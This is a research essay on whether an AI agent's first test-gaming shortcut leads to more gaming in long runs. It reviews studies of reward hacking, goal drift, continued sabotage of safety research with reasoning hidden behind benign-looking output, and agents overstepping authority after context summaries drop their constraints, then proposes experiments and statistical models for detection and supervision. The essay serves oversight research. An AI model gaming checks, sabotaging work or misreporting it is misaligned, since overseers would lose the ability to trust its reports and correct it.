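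Telling Gemma3 models to write out their steps was not enough to stop them from doing worse after a history of errors. In that test, the history included the earlier reasoning and its mistakes.

Current agents generally reason before they act, so they may be largely immune to self-conditioning in its original form. However, the thinking result comes from one family of models on a task where they could ignore their earlier answers. A coding agent has to read its earlier code and tends to follow the precedents it finds there. If the agent also keeps its old reasoning, or copies it into a progress file, the second of the two reasons no longer applies.

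Tests on agents are less reassuring. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a portfolio for a fictional hedge fund. The models were told to maximise profit, but during the run they received messages urging them to cut emissions instead. On their own, all the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted towards the emissions goal in its first 30 steps.

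Qwen3-235B and the non-thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Thinking models resisted it better, but not uniformly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with thinking on, usually identified the right goal but then struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently pursued it. In a version of the experiment where the agent had to switch goals after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 reliably eliminated the drift within ten steps of taking over.

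Most of the other models in that version invested new money correctly but did not sell the stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues measured drift by what the portfolio contained, so part of what they call inherited drift was old stock that the new agent had not sold. Erasing the old messages would not have changed the holdings. A more explicit instruction to use the whole budget, including existing stocks, was enough to make GPT-5-mini consistent. For thinking agents, a past shortcut may therefore matter more because its results remain in place than because the agent imitates it.

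The researchers also reversed the goal partway through a run, so that each model's history showed it pursuing what was now the wrong goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to the new goal with thinking off, but usually switched with thinking on. This supports the idea that thinking reduces the influence of a model's earlier actions, although following outdated instructions is not gaming.

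### Commitment and repeated deception

An agent might also game again to protect work it built on the first shortcut. Researchers have tested models for a related human bias, escalation of commitment, by asking them to make decisions about failing investments. Barkett and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini play a finance executive who puts $10 million into one of two divisions, learns how it performed over the next five years, and then divides another $20 million between the two.

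When the model had chosen a division itself and that division then did badly, the model gave it $4.65 million on average. When a predecessor had made the first choice, the model gave the failing division $5.18 million. People tend to invest more after a bad outcome if they made the first choice themselves, so this small difference is the opposite of escalation. As an adviser, the model endorsed none of 500 proposals to reinvest in a failing division.

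Other conditions produced the bias. When two copies of the model had to decide jointly as equals, 99.2% of trials ended in escalation, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised. A model cast as an executive who had championed a failing division for over 20 years gave that division 69% of the money on average. But the prompt also tied the executive's stock options to the division and gave the executive a divorce and tuition fees, so the result does not isolate the effect of past commitment.

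Having already spent money on a project raises the share of people who continue it by about 35 percentage points. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no such sunk-cost effect in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whether or not the prompt named the bias and whether the scenario came from a textbook or was newly invented. Bose also cites tests of eight models in which the effect was weak or negligible. According to *CogBias* (2026), however, Malberg and colleagues found in 2024 that models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even when the expected value favoured stopping.

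In all these experiments, the past investment is only described in a few sentences of the prompt, and changing course does not mean redoing any work. The negative results are therefore evidence against a human-like attachment to past choices, but not against the simpler motive of avoiding extra work. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would vary how many later steps depend on the false result and measure how often the agent repairs it.

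There is even less evidence on repeated deception. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025), up to 88% of models' deceptive follow-up answers were consistent with their first lie. But the researchers had told the models to deceive, and that instruction was a shared cause of every lie in the conversation.

### Misconduct in the history

There also seems to be no published experiment that inserts a reward hack into an agent's history and measures whether the agent games again. Roth and colleagues came closest with their ten games of Wordle, but they observed hacks the models chose themselves. The most similar experiments that do insert misconduct use harmful advice and sabotage.

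Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, showed models eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, then asked unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers. In one test, the advice appeared either as the model's own earlier replies or as output from a tool. When the final message was neutral, a record of harmful replies did not change the models' general behaviour much. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 both gave misaligned answers between 0% and 4.8% of the time in every condition.

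Rates rose sharply when the final message also asked the model to keep to the pattern, attitude and decision rule of the earlier text. Gemini's rate rose by about 45 percentage points, regardless of who appeared to have written the advice. Grok's reached 35% for finance and 19% for sports when the advice appeared as its own replies, but stayed below 2% when the advice appeared as tool output. In a related test that presented the same advice either as examples to imitate or as documents to consult, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no effect.

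These results count against a strong form of self-consistency, in which a few bad acts are enough to give a model a generally bad character. They don't show whether the models would have repeated the same kind of bad advice, which is closer to an agent reusing an exploit. An instruction to follow a project's existing conventions might have the same effect as Liu and colleagues' request to keep to the pattern, if a shortcut had become one of those conventions.

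*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) used a setting closer to real agent work. Four Claude models acted as research agents inside an AI company, in scenarios that gave them chances to undermine safety research. None sabotaged anything when they started from scratch.

The researchers then ran a continuation test to see what a model does when given a run that already contains misconduct. A separate model wrote runs in which an agent had reasoned about sabotage and begun to carry it out. The researchers cut these runs off at various points and gave them to the four models as their own history. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and a preview version of Opus 4.7 in none.

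Three of the four models committed sabotage only when given the history. This is state dependence in Heckman's sense. But the inserted runs contained a plan, arguments for it and half-finished work as well as a precedent, so the test cannot show which of these mattered. In its summary of the study, UK AISI calls the evidence less direct than the test from scratch, because a model may never encounter such a history in practice. A model might encounter one if it took over another model's run.

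A model that never starts sabotaging has no sabotage to continue, but observing no unprompted sabotage doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If each model went through all 297 scenarios once, zero cases would still be compatible with a rate of up to about 1%.

The rates of 0% to 7% are for sabotage and are not estimates for gaming, which is usually an attempt to pass a task rather than to make research fail. Models might also continue gaming more readily than sabotage, because a hard-coded test result is far less conspicuous in a history than open discussion of undermining safety research.

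When the inserted history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, the model's reasoning and output did not match 65% of the time. It typically reasoned about sabotage while presenting the work as benign. For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 5% to 8%. A researcher who counted events using only what the agent reported would miss many like these.

### Whether models recognise inserted text

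Continuation tests rely on prefill, which is text placed in a model's context as if the model had written it. If the model can distinguish prefill from its own output, the test may not measure how it would respond to its own misconduct.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave models misaligned runs to continue and then asked whether they had written the earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of them. It may have recognised that the text was not its own, or it may deny any misconduct, including its own. Telling these apart would require seriously misaligned runs that Opus 4.5 had produced itself, which are hard to obtain, so the 88% figure has no false-positive control.

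Ordinary coding runs show why a control matters. Some models, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim successful runs as their own than failed ones, but Claude Opus 4.6 denied that most of its own successful runs were its work. Models also responded to incidental formatting. Opus 4.5 cited hidden tags that the testing software had added to another model's messages, and removing the tags changed its answers.

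The researchers did have a control when they used harmless preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They inserted text arguing for the option the model normally rejects. When asked, Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text appeared, and never disowned text it had written. With the most leading question, it identified 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

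Recognising inserted text and resisting it were partly separate. When the researchers invented an entire earlier reply, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without identifying the insertion in 28% of trials. When they wrote only the opening of its current answer, it identified the insertion but went along with it, also in 28% of trials. Models told only to continue a conversation almost never remarked on replaced text, so silence does not show that a model has accepted the history as its own.

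The possible error is large. Suppose a model recognises 88% of inserted runs and never continues one that it recognises. A measured continuation rate of 3% would correspond to 25% among the runs that it took for its own. This is an extreme case, since models sometimes continue text they have identified as foreign. Kirk and colleagues found low prefill awareness in their four models, which did not include Opus 4.5. But all four could tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, which may have affected their behaviour in another way.

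Inserted text can also have no effect because it fits badly with the text around it. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes scenarios in which a model might resort to blackmail or report wrongdoing. Inserting sentences written by hand or taken from other models barely changed how often it did so, and the model often ignored them or quickly reversed course. Sentences resampled from the model itself at the same point had larger effects. The problem is probably smaller in the running-sum task, where each answer is a bare number. But for a shortcut that takes 30 commands and a page of reasoning, a null result might only mean that the insertion was unconvincing.

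### Branching a run at its first shortcut

A better experiment would let the agent take its first shortcut unprompted. Researchers would run agents on long projects and save the complete state of the files and the conversation at regular intervals. When an agent games for the first time, they would continue the run many times over in four versions:

- **As it happened.** The agent carries on from the shortcut with nothing changed.
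- **Honest work.** The researchers return the agent to a point before it found the weakness in the test, and sample new continuations until it completes the step honestly.
- **Known but unused.** They return it to a point after it found the weakness but before it used it, and again sample until it completes the step honestly.
- **Another agent's shortcut.** The files stay as they are, but the record attributes the shortcut to a colleague whose work the agent has taken over.

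All four versions then continue with the same later steps, and the researchers record whether the agent reuses the exploit, finds a new one, or repairs or reports the first.

Sampling again is better than deleting the shortcut from the transcript. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects deletion because it leaves the agent in a situation that would not normally arise. The paper also notes that a step with almost no direct effect on the final decision can still matter a great deal by changing a later step, so researchers should let each version of the run continue freely instead of scoring only the next action.

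The files have to match the record as well. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, froze agents at 319 points where they had saved a wrong value while filling in a grid. Other models then continued the task. With the record unedited, they got 50% of the next few entries right. When the researchers rewrote the record to show the correct value but left the wrong one in the grid, the share fell to 44%. A truthful note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised it to 66%. Researchers who replaced a shortcut with honest work only in the transcript would partly be measuring the effect of this kind of mismatch. Sampling a new continuation avoids the problem because the agent actually does the work.

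Only the fourth version requires editing, and earlier results suggest that the edit could matter. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), Chen, Su and colleagues moved a wrong claim, unchanged, from the model's own thoughts to another source, such as a user message. Models then explicitly corrected it 23 to 93 percentage points more often, with a significant difference in 10 of 12 settings. An agent might likewise be more likely to report a colleague's shortcut than its own. To check that the edit itself is not responsible, the researchers could add an equally long, uninformative note to the first version. Such notes can also affect results, though. In one of Pakhomov and colleagues' tests, a neutral note raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 7 points.

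The four versions would separate most of the explanations for why later gaming follows the first shortcut:

| Explanation | As it happened | Honest work | Known but unused | Another agent's shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated context | High | Low | Low | High |
| Sunk commitments | High | Low | Low | High, or somewhat lower |
| Self-consistency | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Discovery | High | Low | High | High |
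| Shared cause | High | High | High | High |

Contaminated context and sunk commitments produce nearly the same pattern. A fifth version could distinguish them by using the repair described earlier, which corrects the false work but leaves the shortcut on record.

The honest-work version also shows how much runs already differ at the start. Replacing the shortcut with honest work would sharply reduce later gaming under the urn model but leave it unchanged under the mixture model. A smaller reduction would mean that both mechanisms are at work, and its size would indicate how much each contributes.

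Some agents may never complete the step honestly, no matter how many times the researchers sample. Dropping those runs would bias the result, because a test that no honest solution can pass is one of the most likely shared causes of the gaming events in a run. The researchers should report these runs separately, and could repair the test to see whether later gaming stops.

The experiment would need many repetitions, since agents behave differently each time. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) warns that a single pair of continuations does not establish what an action caused. If 20% of continuations gamed again after the shortcut and 10% did so after honest work, detecting the difference four times out of five would take about 200 independent continuations of each version. They should come from many different runs, because continuations of the same run share its task and earlier choices.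 Pakhomov and colleagues completed 2,552 continuations from 319 saved states, so an experiment of this size is feasible. However, their continuations were limited to 24 steps, and ones that last for days would need far more computing.

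## What each model predicts for a run of several days

Suppose an agent games in 2% of one-hour runs, where an hour counts as gamed if it contains at least one gaming event. Five versions of the three models reproduce that rate exactly. For a run of 100 hours, a little over four days, their forecasts range from a 5% to an 87% chance of any gaming, and from 2 to 23.5 gamed hours on average. The parameters are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real agent.

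### Five forecasts from the same rate

If hours are independent, the chance that all 100 are clean is 0.98^100, or 13%. That leaves an 87% chance of at least one gamed hour, and the expected number is 100 × 0.02 = 2.

Now suppose 5% of runs are prone to gaming and the agent never games in the rest. In a prone run, the agent games in 40% of hours, so the one-hour rate is 0.05 × 0.4, again 2%. If each run stays prone or safe throughout, the chance of any gaming in 100 hours is 0.05 × (1 − 0.6^100), or 5%. A prone run has 40 gamed hours on average, so the expected number across all runs is 0.05 × 40 = 2.

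The shared cause may also change as the agent moves between parts of the project. If each ten-hour stretch has its own 5% chance of being prone to gaming, the chance that a given stretch contains gaming is 0.05 × (1 − 0.6^10), or 4.97%. Over ten stretches, the chance of any gaming is 1 − 0.9503^10, or 40%. The expected number of gaming events is still 2.

Under contagion, every run starts with a 2% chance of gaming per hour. Suppose a gamed hour raises the chance to 40% for the next hour only. The long-run share of gamed hours is then 0.02/(0.02 + 0.6), or 3.2%, by the formula for the two-state chain. The agent starts slightly below that rate because nothing precedes its first hour, but the expected number of gamed hours in 100 still rounds to 3.2.

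If the effect is permanent, the chance of gaming stays at 40% for every hour after the first gamed one. Up to and including that hour, the chance is 2% rather than 40%. This period lasts (1 − 0.98^100)/0.02 = 43.4 hours on average, counting 100 hours for a run that stays clean, so the expected number of gamed hours is 100 × 0.4 − 43.4 × 0.38 = 23.5. Neither kind of contagion affects the first event, so the chance of any gaming is 87% in both cases.

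| Model | Chance of any gaming in 100 hours | Expected gamed hours | Expected gamed hours in an affected run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 87% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Shared cause, fixed for the run | 5% | 2.0 | 40 |
| Shared cause, redrawn every ten hours | 40% | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Contagion lasting one hour | 87% | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Permanent contagion | 87% | 23.5 | 27 |

The differences between these models appear only when an agent keeps working after the first hour. Even a million one-hour runs could not distinguish between them if each run is recorded only as a yes or no.

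The forecast for permanent contagion depends heavily on the assumed 40% hourly chance after the first event. The expected number of events would be 12.2 if that chance were 20%, and 3.1 if the first event only doubled the hourly chance to 4%. The second figure is about the same as for the stronger contagion that lasts one hour. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how much an event raises the chance of gaming and how long the increase lasts.

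The chance of a first event may not stay at 2% either. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measured a similar hazard in a simulated test of self-control, where models had to keep waiting and failed if they ate. GPT-4o-mini's hazard was low and nearly flat. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B mostly failed in the first two or three minutes, while Llama 3.1 8B had a second peak near the end. A rate from one-hour runs would overstate the risk in later hours if gaming mostly happened early, and understate it if gaming had a late peak.

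Differences between AI models can matter as much as the choice of statistical model. *SWE-Marathon* reports on 1,300 runs with time limits of two to ten hours. In 10.2% of them, the agent submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the checker, although the benchmark's defences caught every attempt. The rate was 26.0% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, with 200 runs each. These are lower bounds, because the audit could not detect exploits that left no trace.

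If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one bypass in ten such runs in a row would be 95% for GPT-5.5 and 5% for Opus 4.7. Averaging the two models' per-run rates before projecting over ten runs gives 76%, while averaging the two forecasts gives 50%. Averaging the rates first leaves out the known difference between the two models' runs.

### Stopping and replacing the agent

If a supervisor ends the run at the first gamed hour, the run can have at most one, so the expected number of gamed hours equals the chance that the agent games at all. Under permanent contagion, the expected number falls from 23.5 to 0.87. Under independence, it falls from 2.0 to 0.87, but only because the agent does less work. The average run lasts 43 hours instead of 100, and the agent still games in 2% of the hours it works.

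The supervisor could instead bring in a fresh agent after every gamed hour until 100 hours of work are complete. The expected number of gamed hours is then 2.0 under both independence and permanent contagion. Replacing the agent makes no difference under independence, but under permanent contagion it prevents more than nine-tenths of the gaming without any loss of working time, assuming the new agent doesn't pick up the habit from the old one's files or notes.

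If a shared cause is fixed for the run, the effect of replacing the agent depends on the cause. If the cause is an early choice of plan, replacing the agent reduces the expected number of gaming events from 2.0 to 0.05, because a fresh agent has a 95% chance of being safe. If the cause is an impossible test, the expected number stays at 2.0.

Ordinary failures include both kinds. Returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied.

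These calculations also assume that the supervisor notices a gamed hour as soon as it ends. Each hour of delay adds 0.4 gamed hours on average under permanent contagion, but 0.02 under independence. Detecting gaming an hour sooner therefore prevents 20 times as many gamed hours under permanent contagion, even though the chance that the run contains any gaming is the same in both models.

### Checking a few hours of work

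Reading all 100 hours of a run may be too expensive. Suppose a reviewer picks five different hours at random and always recognises gaming in them. For a run with 23 gamed hours, the chance that the reviewer finds at least one is

1 − (77/100 × 76/99 × 75/98 × 74/97 × 73/96) = 74%.

For a run with two gamed hours, the chance that spot checks find any gaming is only 1 − (95 × 94)/(100 × 99), or 10%. Spot checks work well when gaming fills a large part of a few runs and badly when most runs contain only a little of it.

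A clean spot check also means different things under different models. If a shared cause is fixed for the whole run, five clean hours reduce the chance that the run is prone from 5% to 0.4%, so the reviewer has good reason to trust the rest. If gaming events are independent, the five clean hours provide no information about the other 95, which together still have an 85% chance of containing gaming.

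Under permanent contagion, gaming builds up over time, so a reviewer who reads the last five hours will find it in about 80% of runs, compared with about 65% for five random hours. Under independence, or with a cause fixed for the run, any five hours are equally likely to reveal gaming. Late checks are therefore better if permanent contagion is a serious possibility, although they find the problem only after most of the work is done.

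### Resets and subtask boundaries

Permanent contagion requires something to carry the effect of the first shortcut through the remaining days. An agent's context may not last that long, because the software around the model usually replaces it with a summary when it nears its limit. Developers call this compaction.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied compaction in tasks with time limits of six to ten hours. When they triggered compaction at 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex went through about 28 compactions per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five. A run of several days could include dozens of compactions.

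A forecaster can treat the effect of these resets as an assumption to vary. At one extreme, each reset erases the influence of earlier gaming completely. Moving to a new subtask could similarly end one shared cause and start another. The table shows what happens to the 100-hour forecasts if such a fresh start comes at regular intervals:

| Interval between fresh starts | Shared cause: chance of any gaming | Contagion that lasts until the next fresh start: expected gamed hours |
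|---|---|---|
| Never | 5% | 23.5 |
| 50 hours | 10% | 15.8 |
| 25 hours | 19% | 9.9 |
| 10 hours | 40% | 5.2 |
| 1 hour | 87% | 2.0 |

If the agent gets a fresh start every hour, both models become the independent model. Under a shared cause, frequent fresh starts raise the chance of at least one gaming event, because the agent has more chances to enter a period when it is prone to gaming, but the expected number of events stays at 2. Under contagion, they lower the expected number, while the chance of at least one event stays at 87%. If fresh starts come every ten hours but each has only a 50% chance of clearing the contagion, the expected number is 9.7 instead of 5.2.

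A real reset may not clear the effect, depending on what makes it persist. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, the agent's files stayed on disk, as they would in most projects, so a hard-coded result would survive every reset. Knowledge of an exploit would survive only if the summary or the files contained it.

Gaming can also continue across subtask boundaries. In the Wordle experiments by Roth and colleagues, each game was a separate subtask, but the models remembered the earlier games and kept opening the answer file. Hiding old turns reduced errors in the running-total experiment, and the link between one ordinary mistake and the next may fade within a few steps. But neither result covers an exploit saved in the project's files.

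Resets could also increase gaming by removing the rules against it. Salle and colleagues tested this on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The instructions forbid copying the program, using the internet, and submitting anything but an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Opus 4.6.

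Forgetting a rule did not clearly lead agents to break it. Agents broke a rule before the next reset in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) where the summary had omitted it, and in 3 of 1,040 cases (0.3%) where the summary had kept it. With so few violations, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Salle and colleagues write in their main text that gaming began before the first reset, but their detailed results support this only for Opus 4.6, which broke a rule before any reset in 10 of its 12 violating runs. The two GPT models did so in only 1 of their 21. This result does not show that resets caused the GPT models' later violations, since their summaries omitted most of the rules almost every time.

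*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports a much larger effect. Agents overstepped their authority in 87% of cases when the summary left out the constraints, and in none when it kept them. In one scenario, an agent had to restore a failed service. Rolling back to an earlier version would have restored it immediately, but the agent had been told to wait for a manager's approval. Once the summary had dropped that instruction, nothing in the agent's context ruled out the rollback. The ProgramBench agents may seldom have faced such a direct temptation between resets, which could explain the smaller effect there.

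A gradual loss of rules would make gaming more common later in a run even if no gaming event caused another. If the hourly chance doubled from 2% to 4% at the halfway point, a model that otherwise treats hours as independent would predict three gamed hours on average and a 95% chance of at least one. A rising rate therefore doesn't establish contagion. The forecaster also needs to know when each reset happened and what the summary kept.

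### How much evidence a long run provides

A long run offers many opportunities, but they are not separate pieces of evidence if gaming at one is correlated with gaming at another. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from each household. They correct for it with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work by Kish in 1965. For runs with m opportunities each and a correlation of ρ between any two in the same run, the design effect is

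1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the total number of opportunities divided by the design effect. Suppose a developer records 50 runs with 200 opportunities each, and the correlation is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95, so the 10,000 opportunities are worth about 913 independent ones. A confidence interval for the average rate should be about 3.3 times as wide as one that assumes all the opportunities are independent.

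Longer runs would barely increase the effective number of opportunities. With 2,000 opportunities per run, the developer would have 100,000 in total, but the effective number would be about 991. It can never exceed the number of runs divided by the correlation, which is 1,000 here. Recording 100 runs of the original length would double the effective number to about 1,826. On a fixed budget, more runs are therefore better than longer ones for estimating an average rate, although only long runs show how gaming develops over several days.

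The effective sample size is an approximation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends a beta-binomial model instead, and the difference can be large when gaming is rare. Suppose the 50 runs contain no gaming. If the 10,000 opportunities were independent, the 95% upper limit on the average rate would be 0.03%. Using the effective sample size of 913 in the same formula gives 0.33%. A beta-binomial model with the correlation fixed at 0.05 gives about 0.13%. But the correlation can't be estimated from runs without any events, so the developer would have to take it from other data or try a range of values.

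For data that do include events, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes clustered standard errors, which use the observed scores to adjust for correlation within a group and so don't require assuming a single correlation. The adjustment would count each run as one observation if all its results were identical, and would disappear if they were unrelated.

The effective sample size also depends on the question. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) reports a document experiment in which 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations at the median and 621 at the 95th percentile. The developer's 10,000 opportunities may be equivalent to 913 independent observations for estimating the average rate of gaming, but they provide only 50 observations of whether a run contains any gaming. Even fewer are available for studying what happens after a first event, because only runs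 with gaming count.

### What to record

The record should state what was counted. If it reports that 2% of runs contained gaming, it should also give the number of gaming events, the number of opportunities, and how both were distributed across runs. Kaur gives an example of a report that left out this kind of information. Anthropic's Claude 2 model card reported harmful output for four of 328 prompts, but the model had answered each prompt five times, so readers could not work out what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful.

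Each event needs a position and a type. Zheng and colleagues recorded when the agent first looked for a weakness, prepared an exploit, attempted it, succeeded, and received the resulting score. They also noted the first visible condition that made the exploit possible, such as a results file the agent could overwrite. These details help distinguish a repeated exploit from a new one, and the discovery of a weakness from its use. The transcript is not always enough to classify an event, and annotators could classify many failed attempts only because the checker's output had survived.

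Wang and colleagues also recorded how each fault was connected to later ones, and whether the connection was observed, supported by an intervention, or only hypothesised. The same labels would be useful for gaming. They would help distinguish an agent copying a hard-coded line from an earlier step, which leaves visible evidence of a connection, from two unrelated exploits on the same afternoon.

The record should also include the opportunities to game that the agent passed up, because hours are a poor measure of them. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which the agent spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a colleague's reply. Such waiting lengthens a run without adding much chance to game. A record that listed only hours would also make the jump in exploit rates that Thaman found at the fifth step look like an effect of time.

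The record should identify the task and the model so that differences between tasks or models are not mistaken for contagion. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives an example from a different setting, in which AI models judged answers repeatedly. Two reasoning models seemed to have much more strongly correlated judgements than the others when correct and incorrect answers were pooled, but the difference disappeared when the two groups were analysed separately. A test for contagion in gaming should likewise estimate the correlation within each combination of task and model. A forecast for a mixture of tasks should still include the differences between tasks, because they make the total less predictable.

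Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether proneness to gaming comes from the task or from the individual run. If 5% of tasks make agents prone to gaming, and one 100-hour run of a task contains gaming, a second will almost certainly contain it too. If instead 5% of runs are prone for reasons unrelated to the task, the second run has only a 5% chance of containing gaming. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) states in its full title that repeated runs can identify hazards of failure within a task and that time-horizon curves cannot. *SWE-Marathon* has five runs for every combination of task and agent.

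### Which results would favour each model

With such records from 100-hour runs, four quantities would separate the five examples:

| Model | Chance of gaming in hour 6 if the first five were clean | Chance in the hour after a gamed hour | Chance 50 hours after a gamed hour | Share of all runs with gaming in hour 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Shared cause, fixed for the run | 0.16% | 40% | 40% | 2% |
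| Shared cause, redrawn every ten hours | 0.16% | 37% | 2% | 2% |
| Contagion lasting one hour | 2% | 40% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Permanent contagion | 2% | 40% | 40% | 35% |

The gaming rate in the hour after a gamed hour is the easiest to measure, but it only distinguishes independence from the other models. A rate that is still high 50 hours later suggests a lasting cause or lasting contagion. The first-event hazard helps distinguish these two. It falls quickly if some runs are prone to gaming from the start, but stays level under permanent contagion, even as the share of all runs with gaming climbs from 2% to 35%.

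Even if the records matched the permanent contagion model perfectly, they would not prove that one gaming event caused the next. The same records could come from agents that reach an impossible part of the project at a random hour, game immediately, and game often from then on. The forecast for an undisturbed run would be the same either way, but replacing the agent would reduce gaming only if doing so also removed the cause.

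A few long runs could rule out some of the models. The chance of three 100-hour runs in a row without a gaming event is about 1 in 430 under independence or either kind of contagion, but 86% with a shared cause fixed for the run. This comparison depends on an accurate starting rate, however. If the 2% hourly rate came from four events in 200 one-hour runs, the true rate could be about 0.5%, and three clean long runs would then occur about one time in five even if every hour were independent.
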